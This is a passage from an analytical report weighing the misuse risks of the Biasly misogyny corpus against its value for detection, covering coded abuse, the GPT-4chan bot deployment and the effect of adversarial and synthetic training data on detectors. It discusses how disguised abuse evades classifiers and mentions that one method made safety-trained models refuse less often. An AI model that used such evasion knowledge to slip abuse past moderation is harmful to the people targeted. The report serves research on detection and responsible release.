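Classifiers are only part of moderation, however. Users report comments, and human moderators read some of them, so a remark that passes the classifier can still be removed. A woman who receives a condescending reply can report it whatever its toxicity score. An audit of a classifier does not cover user reports or human review, and it usually presents each text alone, while a moderator may see the whole conversation.

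Tonneau and colleagues checked which tweets were still online five months later. This method measures the combined effect of software, reviewers and user reports, but cannot separate them. Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had gone, and users may have deleted some of those themselves. Hateful tweets disappeared only slightly more often than harmless ones, and openly violent tweets disappeared no more often than other hateful ones. Even undisguised hate usually stayed up on Twitter in 2022, so disguising it could have added little protection against removal.

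The study also suggests that detectors can be useful even if they aren't accurate enough to act alone. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that the best older classifiers scored highest. Roughly one in 22 tweets in that group would be hateful, which is far too few for automatic removal but makes the group a much better starting point for human reviewers than a random sample. In a simulation using the moderator numbers Twitter had reported, this kind of review prevented an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. More reviewers would have prevented more, but only if the classifier ranked the hateful tweets high enough for someone to read them. Subtle misogyny with a very low score might never reach a reviewer unless a user reported it.

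## Disguised abuse and dataset misuse outside the laboratory

Misogynistic communities wrote about women in coded language years before Biasly appeared, so they did not need a research corpus to get the idea. At least one person has used a published collection of abusive posts to generate new ones, in the 2022 case known as GPT-4chan. But the data in that case was very different from Biasly's, and the forum had little moderation to evade.

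### Coded and indirect misogyny on platforms

*The incel lexicon* (Gothard, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2021) compares 3.57 million comments by 94,704 users of three incel forums on Reddit with 2.08 million random comments from across the site. Incels are an online subculture of men who resent women because they feel entitled to love and sex. Reddit banned the first forum in November 2017 and the second in September 2019, several years before the first Biasly preprint.

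To find the community's distinctive vocabulary, the team ranked words by frequency in each collection, with the most common word ranked 1. Up to a constant, a word's contribution to the difference between the collections is

contribution = |1 / (rank among incels)^(1/3) − 1 / (rank in random comments)^(1/3)|^(3/4)

Gothard and colleagues identified "an extensive coded misogynist vocabulary" by comparing how words rank among incels and elsewhere. A word ranked 64th among incels and 8,000th elsewhere contributes 0.30 to the comparison, while one ranked 1,000th among incels and 8,000th elsewhere contributes 0.11.

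The formula picks out words that distinguish a community, but it can't show why people use them. Gothard and colleagues link the vocabulary to group identity and to humour that makes the misogyny easier to accept. The clearest evasion in their data was a surge of activity in one forum after Reddit banned another, which involved no change of wording.

The Wilson Center, a US policy institute, groups coded language with memes and other tactics for avoiding detection, and calls these tactics the greatest obstacle to enforcement against gendered abuse and disinformation. This is a judgement about how much the tactics matter and doesn't measure how often people use them.

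Some codes are ordinary words. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) looked for words that had gained a derogatory meaning while keeping a harmless one. It started with 21,263 entries from existing lists of abusive terms and checked candidates against old newspapers and more than 52 million online posts from 2001 to 2024, most of them from extremist forums. The filters dropped words that were very rare, very common or missing from Wiktionary, so the 19 words on the final list are not an estimate of how many exist.

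A classifier that always flags words like these will flag harmless uses, and one trained before the new meaning spread may miss abusive ones. Franzese and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate-speech models' macro-F1 fell by more than 10% to 15% on texts from a period far from that of their training data.

Much subtle misogyny does not need coded language. OFAI's *GerMS-AT Dataset* contains 7,984 comments that annotators rated for sexism. Few of the sexist remarks use strong language, and many are indirect or ambiguous. An expert who had been a target of misogyny selected the Facebook comments in the Italian collection by Muti and colleagues by hand. These comments were replies to news about women or to posts on the public pages of communities known to tolerate misogyny, and their most distinctive keywords included no slurs.

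The Italian collection can't show how common implicit misogyny is, because the expert was looking for it. Strathern and Pfeffer's figure of 30.3% for tweets about Amber Heard is closer to a measure of prevalence, but it covers only the most retweeted posts in a single celebrity dispute.

These collections also cannot show that the writers were trying to disguise abuse, because someone who posts "You explained that well, for a woman" may simply talk that way.

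### How much protection disguise provides

The best figures on deliberate disguise come from a study that doesn't concern misogyny. For *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used simulated teenage accounts to collect 186,727 videos over six months from Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese short-video platforms. Their classifier flagged 6.11% of the videos, or about 11,400, as potentially harmful to teenagers, for example because they promoted self-harm or sexualised minors. Of these, 11% used innocent-sounding terms for a harmful subject, and 23% added noise that makes automated detection harder.

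These shares cover only the harmful videos that the classifier recognised, so they omit any video disguised well enough to evade it. Adding noise has little obvious purpose except evasion, so it is stronger evidence of intent than a community's use of slang.

Disguise may not have been necessary, though. Zhou and colleagues found that up to 96% of the harmful videos were still available a month later. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) compared far-right TikTok posts containing explicit written hate with posts that used coded symbols and the wordless opening of a hateful song. Few posts of either kind disappeared, and the rates were similar, so people may have used the codes mainly to signal to each other. However, the researchers could not tell whether TikTok or the users had removed the missing posts.

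All this makes it hard to argue that Biasly would introduce anyone to disguised misogyny. It would also be a poor source of current coded language, since its dialogue comes from films released between 2012 and 2022 and online slang keeps changing. It could, however, offer a large, sorted set of ordinary condescending remarks.

The field studies don't rule out that the corpus would help somebody, because they record people who already disguise their abuse, not people who want to but can't. They also rarely measure how often a disguised post gets past a filter that would have caught the plain version. They are a reason to set the chance of success without the corpus well above zero when calculating added risk, but they don't provide a number.

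### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan was trained on a dataset released to help researchers study online hate. In *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) released 134.5 million posts made between June 2016 and November 2019 on /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Each post comes with seven scores from Perspective API. The team hoped others would use the dataset to train classifiers, among other purposes.

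They also wanted to make the data easier to get, because 4chan permanently deletes old threads and building a system to save them takes some skill. The paper warns readers that the posts are hateful, but its ethics discussion covers only the posters' anonymity and 4chan's terms of service. It does not discuss the risk that someone might train a model to write more such posts.

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, did so about two years later. He further trained GPT-J, a freely available language model, on the collection so that it would continue a text the way a /pol/ user might. According to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022), an AI magazine, Kilcher then had bots post the model's output on /pol/ as if they were people. The bots made more than 30,000 posts in a few days, about 15,000 of them within 24 hours. That was more than a tenth of the board's posts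 that day, The Next Web reported.

Users soon noticed that something was posting constantly all over the board and concluded that it was a bot. Kilcher then adjusted the bots and sent them back, according to *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022).

On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the project. He also released the trained model on Hugging Face, along with the code to run it and a website where anyone could try it, but he did not release the code for the bots. Fortune (2022) reported that he warned the model was "quite vile". In the model's documentation he strongly advised against real-world use without strict limits, although he had just deployed it on a public forum himself.

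#### The argument over harm

Many researchers objected to the bots more than to the training. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, KCramer could understand building and testing such a model but not letting it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, replied that no ethics board would have approved an experiment that exposed people, probably including teenagers, to harmful posts without their consent. She wanted researchers to register and describe their plans before they could download the model.

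Kilcher asked her for a concrete harm that people could cause with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a database of swear words. This argument about added risk has some force. But as Kurenkov pointed out in The Gradient, the finished model saves work for people who can program but don't know how to train a language model. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, these people gain most from a release.

The harm on /pol/ itself is hard to estimate. Kilcher called the project a prank and argued that users there expect both bots and vile language. KCramer tried the demonstration version four times, got abusive text three times, and guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. Four trials are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a model trained on /pol/ very likely produced a lot of abuse. The board already received about 112,000 posts a day during the years Papasavva and colleagues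 studied, so the bots probably added little to what its users saw.

Kilcher also claimed a scientific benefit, because GPT-4chan slightly outperformed GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Kurenkov doubted that the result meant much, since all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. Vee thought the result was useful because it showed that the test was weak. Obtaining it did not require posting anything to 4chan.

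Later in June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning the deployment. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it. According to Vee, 360 people had signed the statement by 5 July. The signatories included Papasavva and Zannettou, whose dataset Kilcher had used.

#### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face first kept GPT-4chan available, on condition that the documentation and video carried clear warnings and that visitors could not run the model on its page. The company's chief executive called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but thought researchers could learn from the model. After more criticism, the company rushed out a gated-access feature and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards, it disabled downloads.

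Kilcher, posting as ykilcher in *Conditions for availability*, offered to accept warnings, registration or other conditions. Hugging Face staff replied that they would block the model indefinitely because they could not find a licence or form of gating that would ensure people used it only for research.

By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and copies were available elsewhere, including on the Internet Archive. The block made the model less convenient to get but could not take it out of circulation.

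Withdrawing the research dataset would not have stopped every imitation either. *GPT4chan Series Release* announces two later models that a hobbyist trained on a separate collection of 4chan posts, mostly from 2023 and none from /pol/.

### Why GPT-4chan is a poor model for Biasly

| | GPT-4chan's training data | Biasly |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 134.5 million forum posts | 10,000 passages of film dialogue |
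| Paired rewrites | None | 2,977 |
| Toxicity scores in the files | Seven per post | None |
| Original source | Threads that 4chan deletes | An existing collection of subtitles |

Kilcher's model learned to imitate raw posts in bulk. It had no paired examples showing how to soften a remark while keeping the prejudice, and it didn't need them on /pol/, which Papasavva and colleagues describe as having "very little moderation". Volunteer moderators seem to have removed only about 6% of its threads. The bots' success at posting there is therefore not evidence that they could have got past a toxicity classifier. Kilcher argued that the logins on most websites would have stopped his method, and even 4chan eventually blocked him.

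The 4chan collection is in one respect better suited to evasion than Biasly, because it includes Perspective's scores. Anyone could search it for hateful posts that Perspective rated low. Neither Kurenkov nor Vee describes Kilcher using the scores this way.

The case shows that people who download a dataset can ignore its stated purpose. The 4chan collection probably saved Kilcher more work than Biasly would save a malicious user, because most of the collected posts were no longer on 4chan.

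### The search for misuse of paired corpora

Searches of research papers and the web for Biasly by name in late 2026 found the project's own pages and research on detection, but no reports of misuse. The searches did not cover news archives or the misuse of other paired corpora, such as ParaDetox and APPDIA. The clearest documented reuse of Biasly is the Swedish dataset by Kukk and colleagues, which is a beneficial use.

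The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has misused the corpus. A case becomes public only if somebody notices the abuse, connects it to the dataset and publishes what they found. People noticed GPT-4chan because its bots posted so much, and Kilcher publicly connected the posts to the dataset in a video. The AI Incident Database, a public register of such cases, lists it with press coverage such as Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). A person who used Biasly to write a few condescending comments would leave no such record, and the better the abuse was disguised, the less likely anyone would be to notice it.

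Download records show little about who uses released files or how. Biasly's users have to share their contact information, which may identify who downloaded the files but not what they did with them or whether they passed on a copy. Kurenkov asserted that academics clearly did not account for GPT-4chan's 1,400 downloads, but he gave no evidence about who did.

The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that nobody has misused Biasly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone notices a person's misuse, a 5% chance that they then trace it to the corpus, and a 50% chance that they publish the finding. The chance of a public report is then 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50, or 0.25% per misuser. If 20 people had misused the corpus independently, the chance of no report would be 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%. Someone who initially gave equal odds to 20 misusers and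 none should therefore lower the probability of misuse only from 50% to 49%.

If there were 2,000 misusers, the chance of no report would be below 1%. On these assumptions, a lack of reports is good evidence against widespread misuse but almost no evidence against misuse by a few people.

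## Does training on such data improve detection?

Sheppard and colleagues justify the risk of their corpus by arguing that it could help people build detectors. They did not test that benefit on social media, but other teams have trained detectors on similar material: texts that annotators wrote to fool a model, minimal rewrites, and machine-written hate speech. The detectors usually improved, but the gains were often much smaller on ordinary posts than on the teams' own tests, and some came with many more false positives.

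### Adversarial data collection

In adversarial data collection, people look for a detector's mistakes, and developers use what they find to train the next version. A round has four steps:

1. Developers train a detector on existing labelled texts.
2. Annotators enter new texts and see immediately how the detector classifies them. They try to write hateful texts that it misses and harmless texts that it flags.
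3. Other people check the labels, in case the writer was wrong and the detector was right.
4. Developers add the new texts to the training data, retrain the detector and start the next round.

The second step is also what someone trying to get past a filter would do, except that the annotators report what they find.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, collected English texts in four rounds. They trained their first detector on 468,928 texts from 11 existing datasets. Twenty trained annotators then produced 41,255 new texts, 54% of them hateful. From the second round on, half of the new texts were rewrites that changed the original's label. For example, an annotator could make a hateful sentence harmless by changing its target from a minority to the local council.

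The table shows the share of new texts that the detector misclassified in each round. The team did not record types of hate in the first round.

| Type of text | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Threats | – | 18.4% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| Open insults | – | 28.7% | 29.2% | 26.9% |
| Subtle or implicit abuse | – | 40.1% | 53.8% | 44.5% |

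By this measure, the detector got no better at catching subtle abuse. However, the annotators were also getting better at fooling it, and from the third round they took inspiration from real hateful posts. The detector could therefore have improved somewhat even though its error rate stayed flat.

Testing the detectors on the same texts avoids this problem. On test texts from the fourth round, macro-F1 was 0.61 for the first detector and 0.76 for the last. Adding the first round's texts to the training data did not change this score, while adding the second round's raised it to 0.75. The second round was the first to include rewrites, so the rewrites may explain the improvement. But that round's annotators also worked from a list of known weaknesses in detectors, and Vidgen and colleagues did not test the rewrites separately.

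On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, compared with 77% for Perspective API. This result probably overstates the improvement, because the list of weaknesses overlapped with those that HateCheck tests for. Zhang and colleagues later took a detector trained on all four rounds and tested it on three benchmarks of human-written posts, where its F1 score was between 0.67 and 0.82.

### Later rounds with emoji and in German

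In *HATEMOJI*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) started with a detector trained on the data from *Learning from the Worst* and asked annotators to fool it with texts containing emoji. More than 60% of the first texts fooled it, a higher share than in any of the four earlier rounds, so training on one kind of difficult text had not prepared the detector for another.

Training on one round of about 2,000 texts raised the F1 score on emoji texts from 0.49 to 0.77, while the score on texts from the earlier rounds stayed at about 0.84. Two more rounds brought no further improvement.

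The team also built a test suite that pairs hateful sentences containing emoji with versions that have no emoji. In most pairs, both versions mean the same thing, so comparing them comes close to testing evasion. The detector's accuracy was initially 21.7 percentage points lower on the emoji versions, but after three rounds the gap was 3.3 points. This is the best evidence here that training can make a disguise less effective. But the sentences are short and mostly express open hatred, so the result may not apply to condescension.

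For *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) built a German dataset of 10,996 texts in four rounds. Annotators wrote freely in the first round and received more help in the later ones. In the second, they checked machine translations of texts from *Learning from the Worst* that the German detector had misclassified. In the third, they checked newspaper sentences that the detector had flagged, nearly all of which were harmless. In the fourth, they mostly rewrote texts in ways that changed the label.

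Macro-F1 on the dataset's own test rose from 0.62 to 0.82, and the score on a German version of HateCheck rose by a similar amount. Performance fell slightly on the ordinary online comments that the first detector had trained on.

Goldzycher and colleagues also added 800 texts from one round at a time to the original training data. Two of the HateCheck results show how much the choice of texts matters:

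| Texts added to the training data | Implied insults caught | Neutral statements about a group correctly not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 35.7% |
| 800 from the translation round | 97.9% | 4.3% |
| 800 from the rewriting round | 44.2% | 93.6% |
| 800 from all four rounds | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| The full training set | 90.4% | 94.3% |

About 74% of the texts in the translation round were hateful, compared with 39% in the rewriting round. Training on the translation texts therefore made the detector flag almost any mention of a group, while training on the rewriting texts made it miss more than half of the implied insults. Only the mixed sets improved both results. Training a detector on Biasly's harmless rewrites without enough of the misogynistic originals could likewise make it worse at finding subtle misogyny.

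Newer models have overtaken the small ones that all three projects trained. In 2024, GPT-4, given only five examples, scored 0.83 on the German test, slightly above the specially trained detector's 0.82. The projects still show that publishing such data can help defenders, because both later teams built on the data that Vidgen and colleagues had released.

### Machine-written hate speech

Zhang and colleagues used language models to write the training texts for PersonaHate. They used a model to infer descriptions of likely speakers from posts in the 4chan collection that Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan, and added a general set of invented characters. Eight language models then wrote texts about 34 groups in the voices of selected speakers. Six automatic judges labelled each text, and it counted as hateful if at least four of them labelled it hateful. In a check of 400 texts, the majority label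 from three human annotators matched the automatic label 87% of the time.

The team trained detectors on a balanced set of 67,452 texts and tested them on four benchmarks, three written by people and one by language models. The results are less favourable when averaged over only the three human-written benchmarks than over all four. The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, before and after training on PersonaHate.

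| Detector | Human-written benchmarks | Machine-written benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, BERT version | 69.6 → 71.6 | 75.4 → 86.8 |
| Detoxify, RoBERTa version | 69.1 → 69.8 | 78.1 → 87.1 |
| RoBERTa trained on *Learning from the Worst* | 73.8 → 73.8 | 79.4 → 87.8 |
| Cardiff RoBERTa | 77.1 → 76.3 | 82.7 → 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 68.2 → 75.9 | 78.3 → 85.8 |

The first four detectors, which had already been trained on toxic or hateful text, gained between 4 and 11 points on machine-written hate speech but almost nothing on human-written posts. Llama, a general-purpose model, gained about 8 points on both. Synthetic data therefore seems useful for teaching the task to a general-purpose model, but much less useful for improving an existing detector.

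The benchmarks were also easier than real moderation in one respect. Zhang and colleagues removed texts labelled offensive but not hateful, which probably took out many borderline cases. They report no separate results for subtle hate.

They do report one result for women, on the machine-written benchmark. Before training, a very small language model had an F1 score of 23.3% on texts about women. Training on about 2,000 such texts raised this to 55.2%, and training on the full set, which was more than 30 times larger, raised it to 79.6%. The experiment does not show whether the further gain came from the full set's breadth or its size. Either way, a modest corpus about women alone may not be enough to build a good misogyny detector.

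A much larger version of Llama averaged 81.1% across the four benchmarks with no extra training, higher than any detector trained on PersonaHate. The trained detectors' main advantage is that they are cheaper to run. One small model came within 1.4 points of the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B and processed texts about 11 times as fast. That difference could determine whether a small forum with many comments and little money uses a detector at all.

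### Training on minimal rewrites

Biasly's pairs most closely resemble the label-changing rewrites that Sen and colleagues used in 2022. They trained their sexism detector on sexist texts, harmless texts and rewrites, with rewrites making up a quarter of the total. Crowdworkers had written these rewrites for Samory and colleagues' experiment. The hate-speech detector was trained with other rewrites, some removing hate and others adding it. The table compares BERT models trained without and with rewrites, tested on data from sources not used in training.

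| Test | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 64% → 33% | 16% → 37% | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| Sexism, HateCheck sentences about women | 57% → 41% | 32% → 49% | 0.49 → 0.53 |
| Hate speech, posts with identity terms | 44% → 24% | 36% → 43% | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Hate speech, all of HateCheck | 35% → 13% | 24% → 8% | 0.67 → 0.88 |

On the sexism posts, training on the rewrites nearly halved the misses but more than doubled the false positives. Much of this change came from the model flagging more posts overall, whether sexist or harmless. The average of its accuracy on sexist posts and its accuracy on harmless posts rose only from 60% to 65%. On texts from the same source as the training data, where the original model already did well, macro-F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

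The likely cause is which words the crowdworkers changed. If they often make a sexist text harmless by removing the word "women", a model can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of sexism. Sen and colleagues found that rewrites of gendered and identity words led to the most false positives on HateCheck. The hate-speech rewrites more often changed emotional words, which may explain why the model trained on them got better at recognising friendly statements about minorities.

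Biasly could have the same problem as the sexism rewrites. Some of its edits only delete the word "girl", and Sheppard and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged passages in which "girl" referred to a child.

*People Make Better Edits* (2023) tested whether language models could replace the human editors by comparing human rewrites with those from ChatGPT and two older models, using the same amount of training data each time. Detectors trained on human rewrites did best on unfamiliar hate speech, while those trained on a mixture of human and machine rewrites did best on unfamiliar sexism. ChatGPT's rewrites were the most useful of the machine-made ones.

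The machine rewrites often failed to remove the harm. Two researchers labelled 100 rewrites from each model for each task without looking at the originals. They judged 57% of the sexism rewrites to be still sexist and 70% of the hate-speech rewrites to be still hateful. ChatGPT failed less often, in 14% and 42% of cases. One of the older models changed a claim that men are more willing than women to take risks into one that men are less willing, which is still a stereotype. This rewrite was nevertheless labelled harmless in the training data, so a detector would learn to miss similar remarks.

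Current language models are probably better editors, but Biasly's partial rewrites could cause the same error unless developers removed them or labelled them misogynistic.

### What false positives cost when misogyny is rare

Most tests contain far more abuse than a real comment section. In *MISO-BR*, Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti (2026) calculated how much this matters for their corpus of 896 Brazilian Portuguese texts, half of them misogynistic. On a test set of 180 texts, their best detectors caught 74 of the 90 misogynistic texts and wrongly flagged 14 of the 90 harmless ones. Precision was therefore 84% (74 of the 88 flagged texts).

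For any other mix of posts,

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of posts that are misogynistic, r is recall, and f is the share of harmless posts that the detector flags. Here r is 0.822 and f is 0.156. If 5% of posts are misogynistic, precision is

(0.05 × 0.822) / (0.05 × 0.822 + 0.95 × 0.156) = 0.041 / 0.189 = 0.22

Precision falls because there are now 19 harmless posts for every misogynistic one. The table gives the results for 1,000 posts.

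| Share of posts that are misogynistic | Misogynistic posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 411 | 78 | 84% |
| 5% | 41 | 148 | 22% |
| 1% | 8 | 154 | 5% |

For half of the flags to be correct at 5%, the detector could flag only about 4% of harmless posts instead of 16%.

The 22% is rough because the test had only 90 harmless texts. The true value of f could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 24%, which would put precision between 15% and 31%. Real comment sections also contain many posts that have nothing to do with women, and the detector might rarely flag those. On the other hand, Passos and colleagues took a larger share of the harmless texts than of the misogynistic ones from an older dataset, so the detector may have learned to recognise the source. If so, it would do worse on new posts.

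The same formula can estimate how the rewrites in Sen and colleagues' experiment would affect detection on a real site. If 50 of 1,000 posts with gendered words were sexist, the BERT model trained without rewrites would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 152 harmless posts. The model trained with rewrites would catch about 34 but wrongly flag about 352. Precision would fall from 11% to 9%, with about 13 more false positives for each additional sexist post caught, even though macro-F1 had improved.

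Those false positives are posts by ordinary users who happened to mention women. Some of these users may be women describing sexism they have experienced, and Sen and colleagues warn that wrongful moderation can affect people who report or protest against abuse. The harm depends on what the site does with a flag. Automatic removal would silence these users, while human review would mainly take up moderators' time. Passos and colleagues recommend using their corpus only to support human moderators and setting the threshold to suit each site.

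### The missing tests for Biasly

On Biasly's own film dialogue, Sheppard and colleagues' best detector had a recall of 0.725 and a precision of 0.744. If 32% of the test set was misogynistic, as in the whole corpus, the detector wrongly flagged between 11% and 12% of the harmless passages. If only 5% of passages were misogynistic, its precision would be about 25%, close to the figure for the Brazilian detector.

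The Biasly paper did not test whether training on its dataset improves detection on social media. The emoji experiment gives some reason for optimism, since about 2,000 well-chosen texts were enough to correct a specific weakness. Zhang and colleagues had a similar result with only 540 synthetic texts about newly emerging targets of hate, which raised Llama's F1 score on those topics from 61.0% to 76.7%. But both teams made their training texts to match the problem, whereas Biasly's passages come from films.

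To test this fairly, researchers could train the same detector with and without Biasly and compare recall on subtle misogyny in real posts. They would need to set each version's threshold so that both flagged the same share of harmless posts. Otherwise, Biasly could appear to help just by making the detector flag more posts of every kind.

Sheppard and colleagues did not test detection of disguised misogyny either, and Biasly may be poorly suited to training a detector for it. Most of its rewrites are supposed to be harmless, so they serve as examples of text a detector should not flag. Training a detector to recognise disguised misogyny requires rewrites that are still misogynistic and labelled that way. Biasly's partial rewrites could supply some, but these are the same pairs that might help someone evade a classifier.

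## How dataset authors justify release

Sheppard and colleagues published their abuse data with a warning about it, as researchers had done with at least four earlier datasets. In their papers, those researchers acknowledged that someone could use the data to get abuse past a filter, then explained why they were releasing it anyway. When Kaffee and colleagues wrote in 2023, the main language-technology conferences had only recently begun to require statements on ethical impact.

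These statements are good evidence of which risks the researchers considered, but weaker evidence of how large those risks are, because the researchers were explaining a release they had already decided on.

### What the statements cover

Three of the four earlier datasets contain texts that annotators wrote to fool a detector. They are the English collection by Vidgen and colleagues, the emoji texts that Kirk and colleagues collected for *HATEMOJI*, and the German collection by Goldzycher and colleagues. The fourth, EDOS, contains 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab that women labeled for sexism (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023, *SemEval-2023 Task 10*).

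Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced the machine-written hate speech in PersonaHate. For *ArabDiscrim*, Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) collected 293,056 public Arabic Facebook posts that discuss racism and discrimination. For *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, Gajewska (2026) collected 867 comments on a controversy about a celebrity.

| Dataset | Mentions evasion | Mentions generating abuse | Main justification |
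|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues, English | Yes | Yes | No new weaknesses; data unsuited to a powerful generator |
| Kirk and colleagues, emoji | Yes | Yes | The conclusion of the English paper |
| Kirk and colleagues, EDOS | Yes | Yes | Risk "manageable" given the benefit |
| Goldzycher and colleagues, German | Yes | No | Weaknesses already public; release helps defenders |
| Zhang and colleagues, PersonaHate | No | Yes | Public models can already write hate speech |
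| Zaghouani and colleagues, Arabic | No | Yes | Benefits outweigh risks |
| Gajewska, Polish | No | No | None |

The seven statements describe the risk of misuse in words such as "unlikely", "small" and "manageable", but none estimates how likely misuse is or how much harm it would do. The researchers measure how well detectors perform, but none of them uses this to estimate how much abuse the release would help to stop.

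The four statements that mention evasion are also not independent of each other. Bertie Vidgen co-wrote the first three papers in the table, and Paul Röttger co-wrote three of the four papers containing these statements. The emoji and EDOS statements both cite the English one.

Gajewska's ethics statement covers privacy, the labelling process and readers' exposure to offensive comments, but not misuse. The paper does report a weakness in detectors, as a BERT model trained on general Polish abuse had a macro-F1 of 0.875 on that kind of text but only 0.568 on the misogyny data. Releasing the corpus probably adds very little risk, though, because it has only 421 misogynistic or stereotyping comments, all from one controversy, and nobody has reworded them to get past a filter.

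The English, emoji and German datasets also contain pairs like Biasly's, because annotators rewrote texts to change the label. The emoji dataset has 2,956 such pairs, almost as many as Biasly has rewrites, and the last round of the English project alone added 5,076 rewrites. None of the three statements mentions that someone could train a model on these pairs to turn harmless text into abuse. Sheppard and colleagues' later warning about Biasly is short but does cover this risk.

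### Known weaknesses

Vidgen and colleagues argue that misuse is unlikely partly because they "do not report any new weaknesses". To support this argument, researchers would have to show that earlier publications had already reported the failures in their data. They would also have to show that people who post abuse could already exploit those failures, since people outside research may not know about a published weakness.

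Vidgen and colleagues have some evidence on the first point, because in the second round their annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses. But knowing that detectors miss indirect abuse is less useful to an evader than having thousands of examples. The paper also gives error rates by type of hate, which average 18% for threats and 55% for expressions of support for hateful groups.

They add that their own models still have limitations. It is hard to see why this would reduce the risk, because a flawed detector is easier to evade. Perhaps they meant that studying a flawed research model would reveal little about the filters platforms use.

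The argument fits the emoji dataset less well. In *HATEMOJI*, Kirk and colleagues cite the earlier conclusion that the risk is small, but also present their work as exposing "critical model weaknesses". Perspective API was 16 percentage points less accurate on hateful sentences with emoji than on versions without them. The team took existing forms of abuse from earlier research and a sample of 3,295 tweets, and added new information about how often detectors missed each form, which is what an evader would most want to know.

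Goldzycher and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone would use their data to find a critical weakness that researchers had not already discussed publicly. Yet their own project shows how useful public examples can be. Annotators approved 3,996 of the machine-translated English texts that the German detector had misclassified, including nearly 3,000 hateful texts that it had failed to flag.

Commercial services also missed some of the translations. Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service misclassified the same 315 texts in the German test set. About two thirds of these came from the translation round, and most were hateful texts that neither service flagged.

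Goldzycher and colleagues do not report how many translations the detector caught, so the experiment does not provide a success rate for evasion. The detector might also have missed many hateful texts that nobody had designed to fool it. Still, the weaknesses were public, as the argument requires, and this did not make them harmless. Anyone could have translated the same English texts.

EDOS has the most useful figures for estimating this risk. Kirk and colleagues ran a competition with the dataset and examined the ten best systems. All ten misclassified the same 162 of 4,000 test comments. About 100 of these were sexist, which is roughly 10% of the 970 sexist comments in the test.

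| Type of sexism | Comments in the test | Share missed by all ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| Denying or justifying discrimination | 94 | 17% |
| Implicit or subtle sexism, including stereotypes | 333 | 12% |
| Threats and incitement | 89 | 10% |
| Open derogation | 454 | 7% |

Some of these misses are probably labelling mistakes. Two of the researchers inspected 100 of the 162 comments and concluded that the original label was wrong in 24.

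The statement warns that malicious users could take inspiration from such failures, but it does not mention the 10% figure. It also calls the risk "manageable given the benefit", which confuses accepting a risk with managing it. A large benefit can justify accepting a risk, but managing it requires some measure against it. The statement describes measures to protect annotators and readers, but none against this kind of misuse.

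### Existing means of writing abuse

In 2020, Vidgen and colleagues argued that the size and composition of their dataset made it unlikely that anyone could train a powerful generator on it. The argument was stronger for training a model from scratch than for adapting an existing one. Biasly's rewriting models learned common edits from fewer than 3,000 rewrites, whereas the dataset from Vidgen and colleagues has 41,255 texts.

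More recently, Zhang and colleagues argue that releasing PersonaHate does not create the ability to generate hate speech, since anyone can already use the language models that generated it. To test this, researchers would need to compare what people can produce with and without the release, including how much it costs them and how often the models refuse.

Zhang and colleagues' paper contains some evidence against its own argument. They report that their method makes safety-trained models refuse less often, which is an advantage over having access to those models alone. They acknowledge that combining the components into a scalable system may add to misuse. They do not estimate by how much, but theirs is the most direct discussion of added risk in the seven statements.

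Existing language models are also irrelevant to some risks that Zaghouani and colleagues name, such as someone using ArabDiscrim to find new targets for harassment or to make discriminatory content spread further. The dataset records each post's shares, comments and reactions, which a language model cannot supply. In August 2024, Meta closed the tool that the team used to collect the posts, so others would find it hard to rebuild the dataset. That increases both the risk that release adds and the dataset's value to researchers.

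The argument that release adds little risk is fairly strong for a corpus like Biasly, because people can write condescending remarks without special data or a language model. Some risk remains, though, so the authors still need to show that the release does some good.

### Gains for defenders

Teams usually justify releasing a dataset by saying it will help people detect abuse. A full test of that justification would compare how much the data improves detection on real posts, and how many services adopt the improved detectors, with how much it helps people evade detection. Most of the teams measured detection, with the uneven results described in the previous section. None of their statements includes a figure for adoption or for how much the data would help someone evade detection.

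Goldzycher and colleagues make the most specific claim, that their release helps services resist "exactly the attacks that could be derived from this dataset". Their closest test of this claim used five kinds of altered spelling in hateful German sentences. Training on the full dataset raised recall for four of them by 3 to 23 percentage points but lowered it by 14 points for the fifth, making that disguise more effective.

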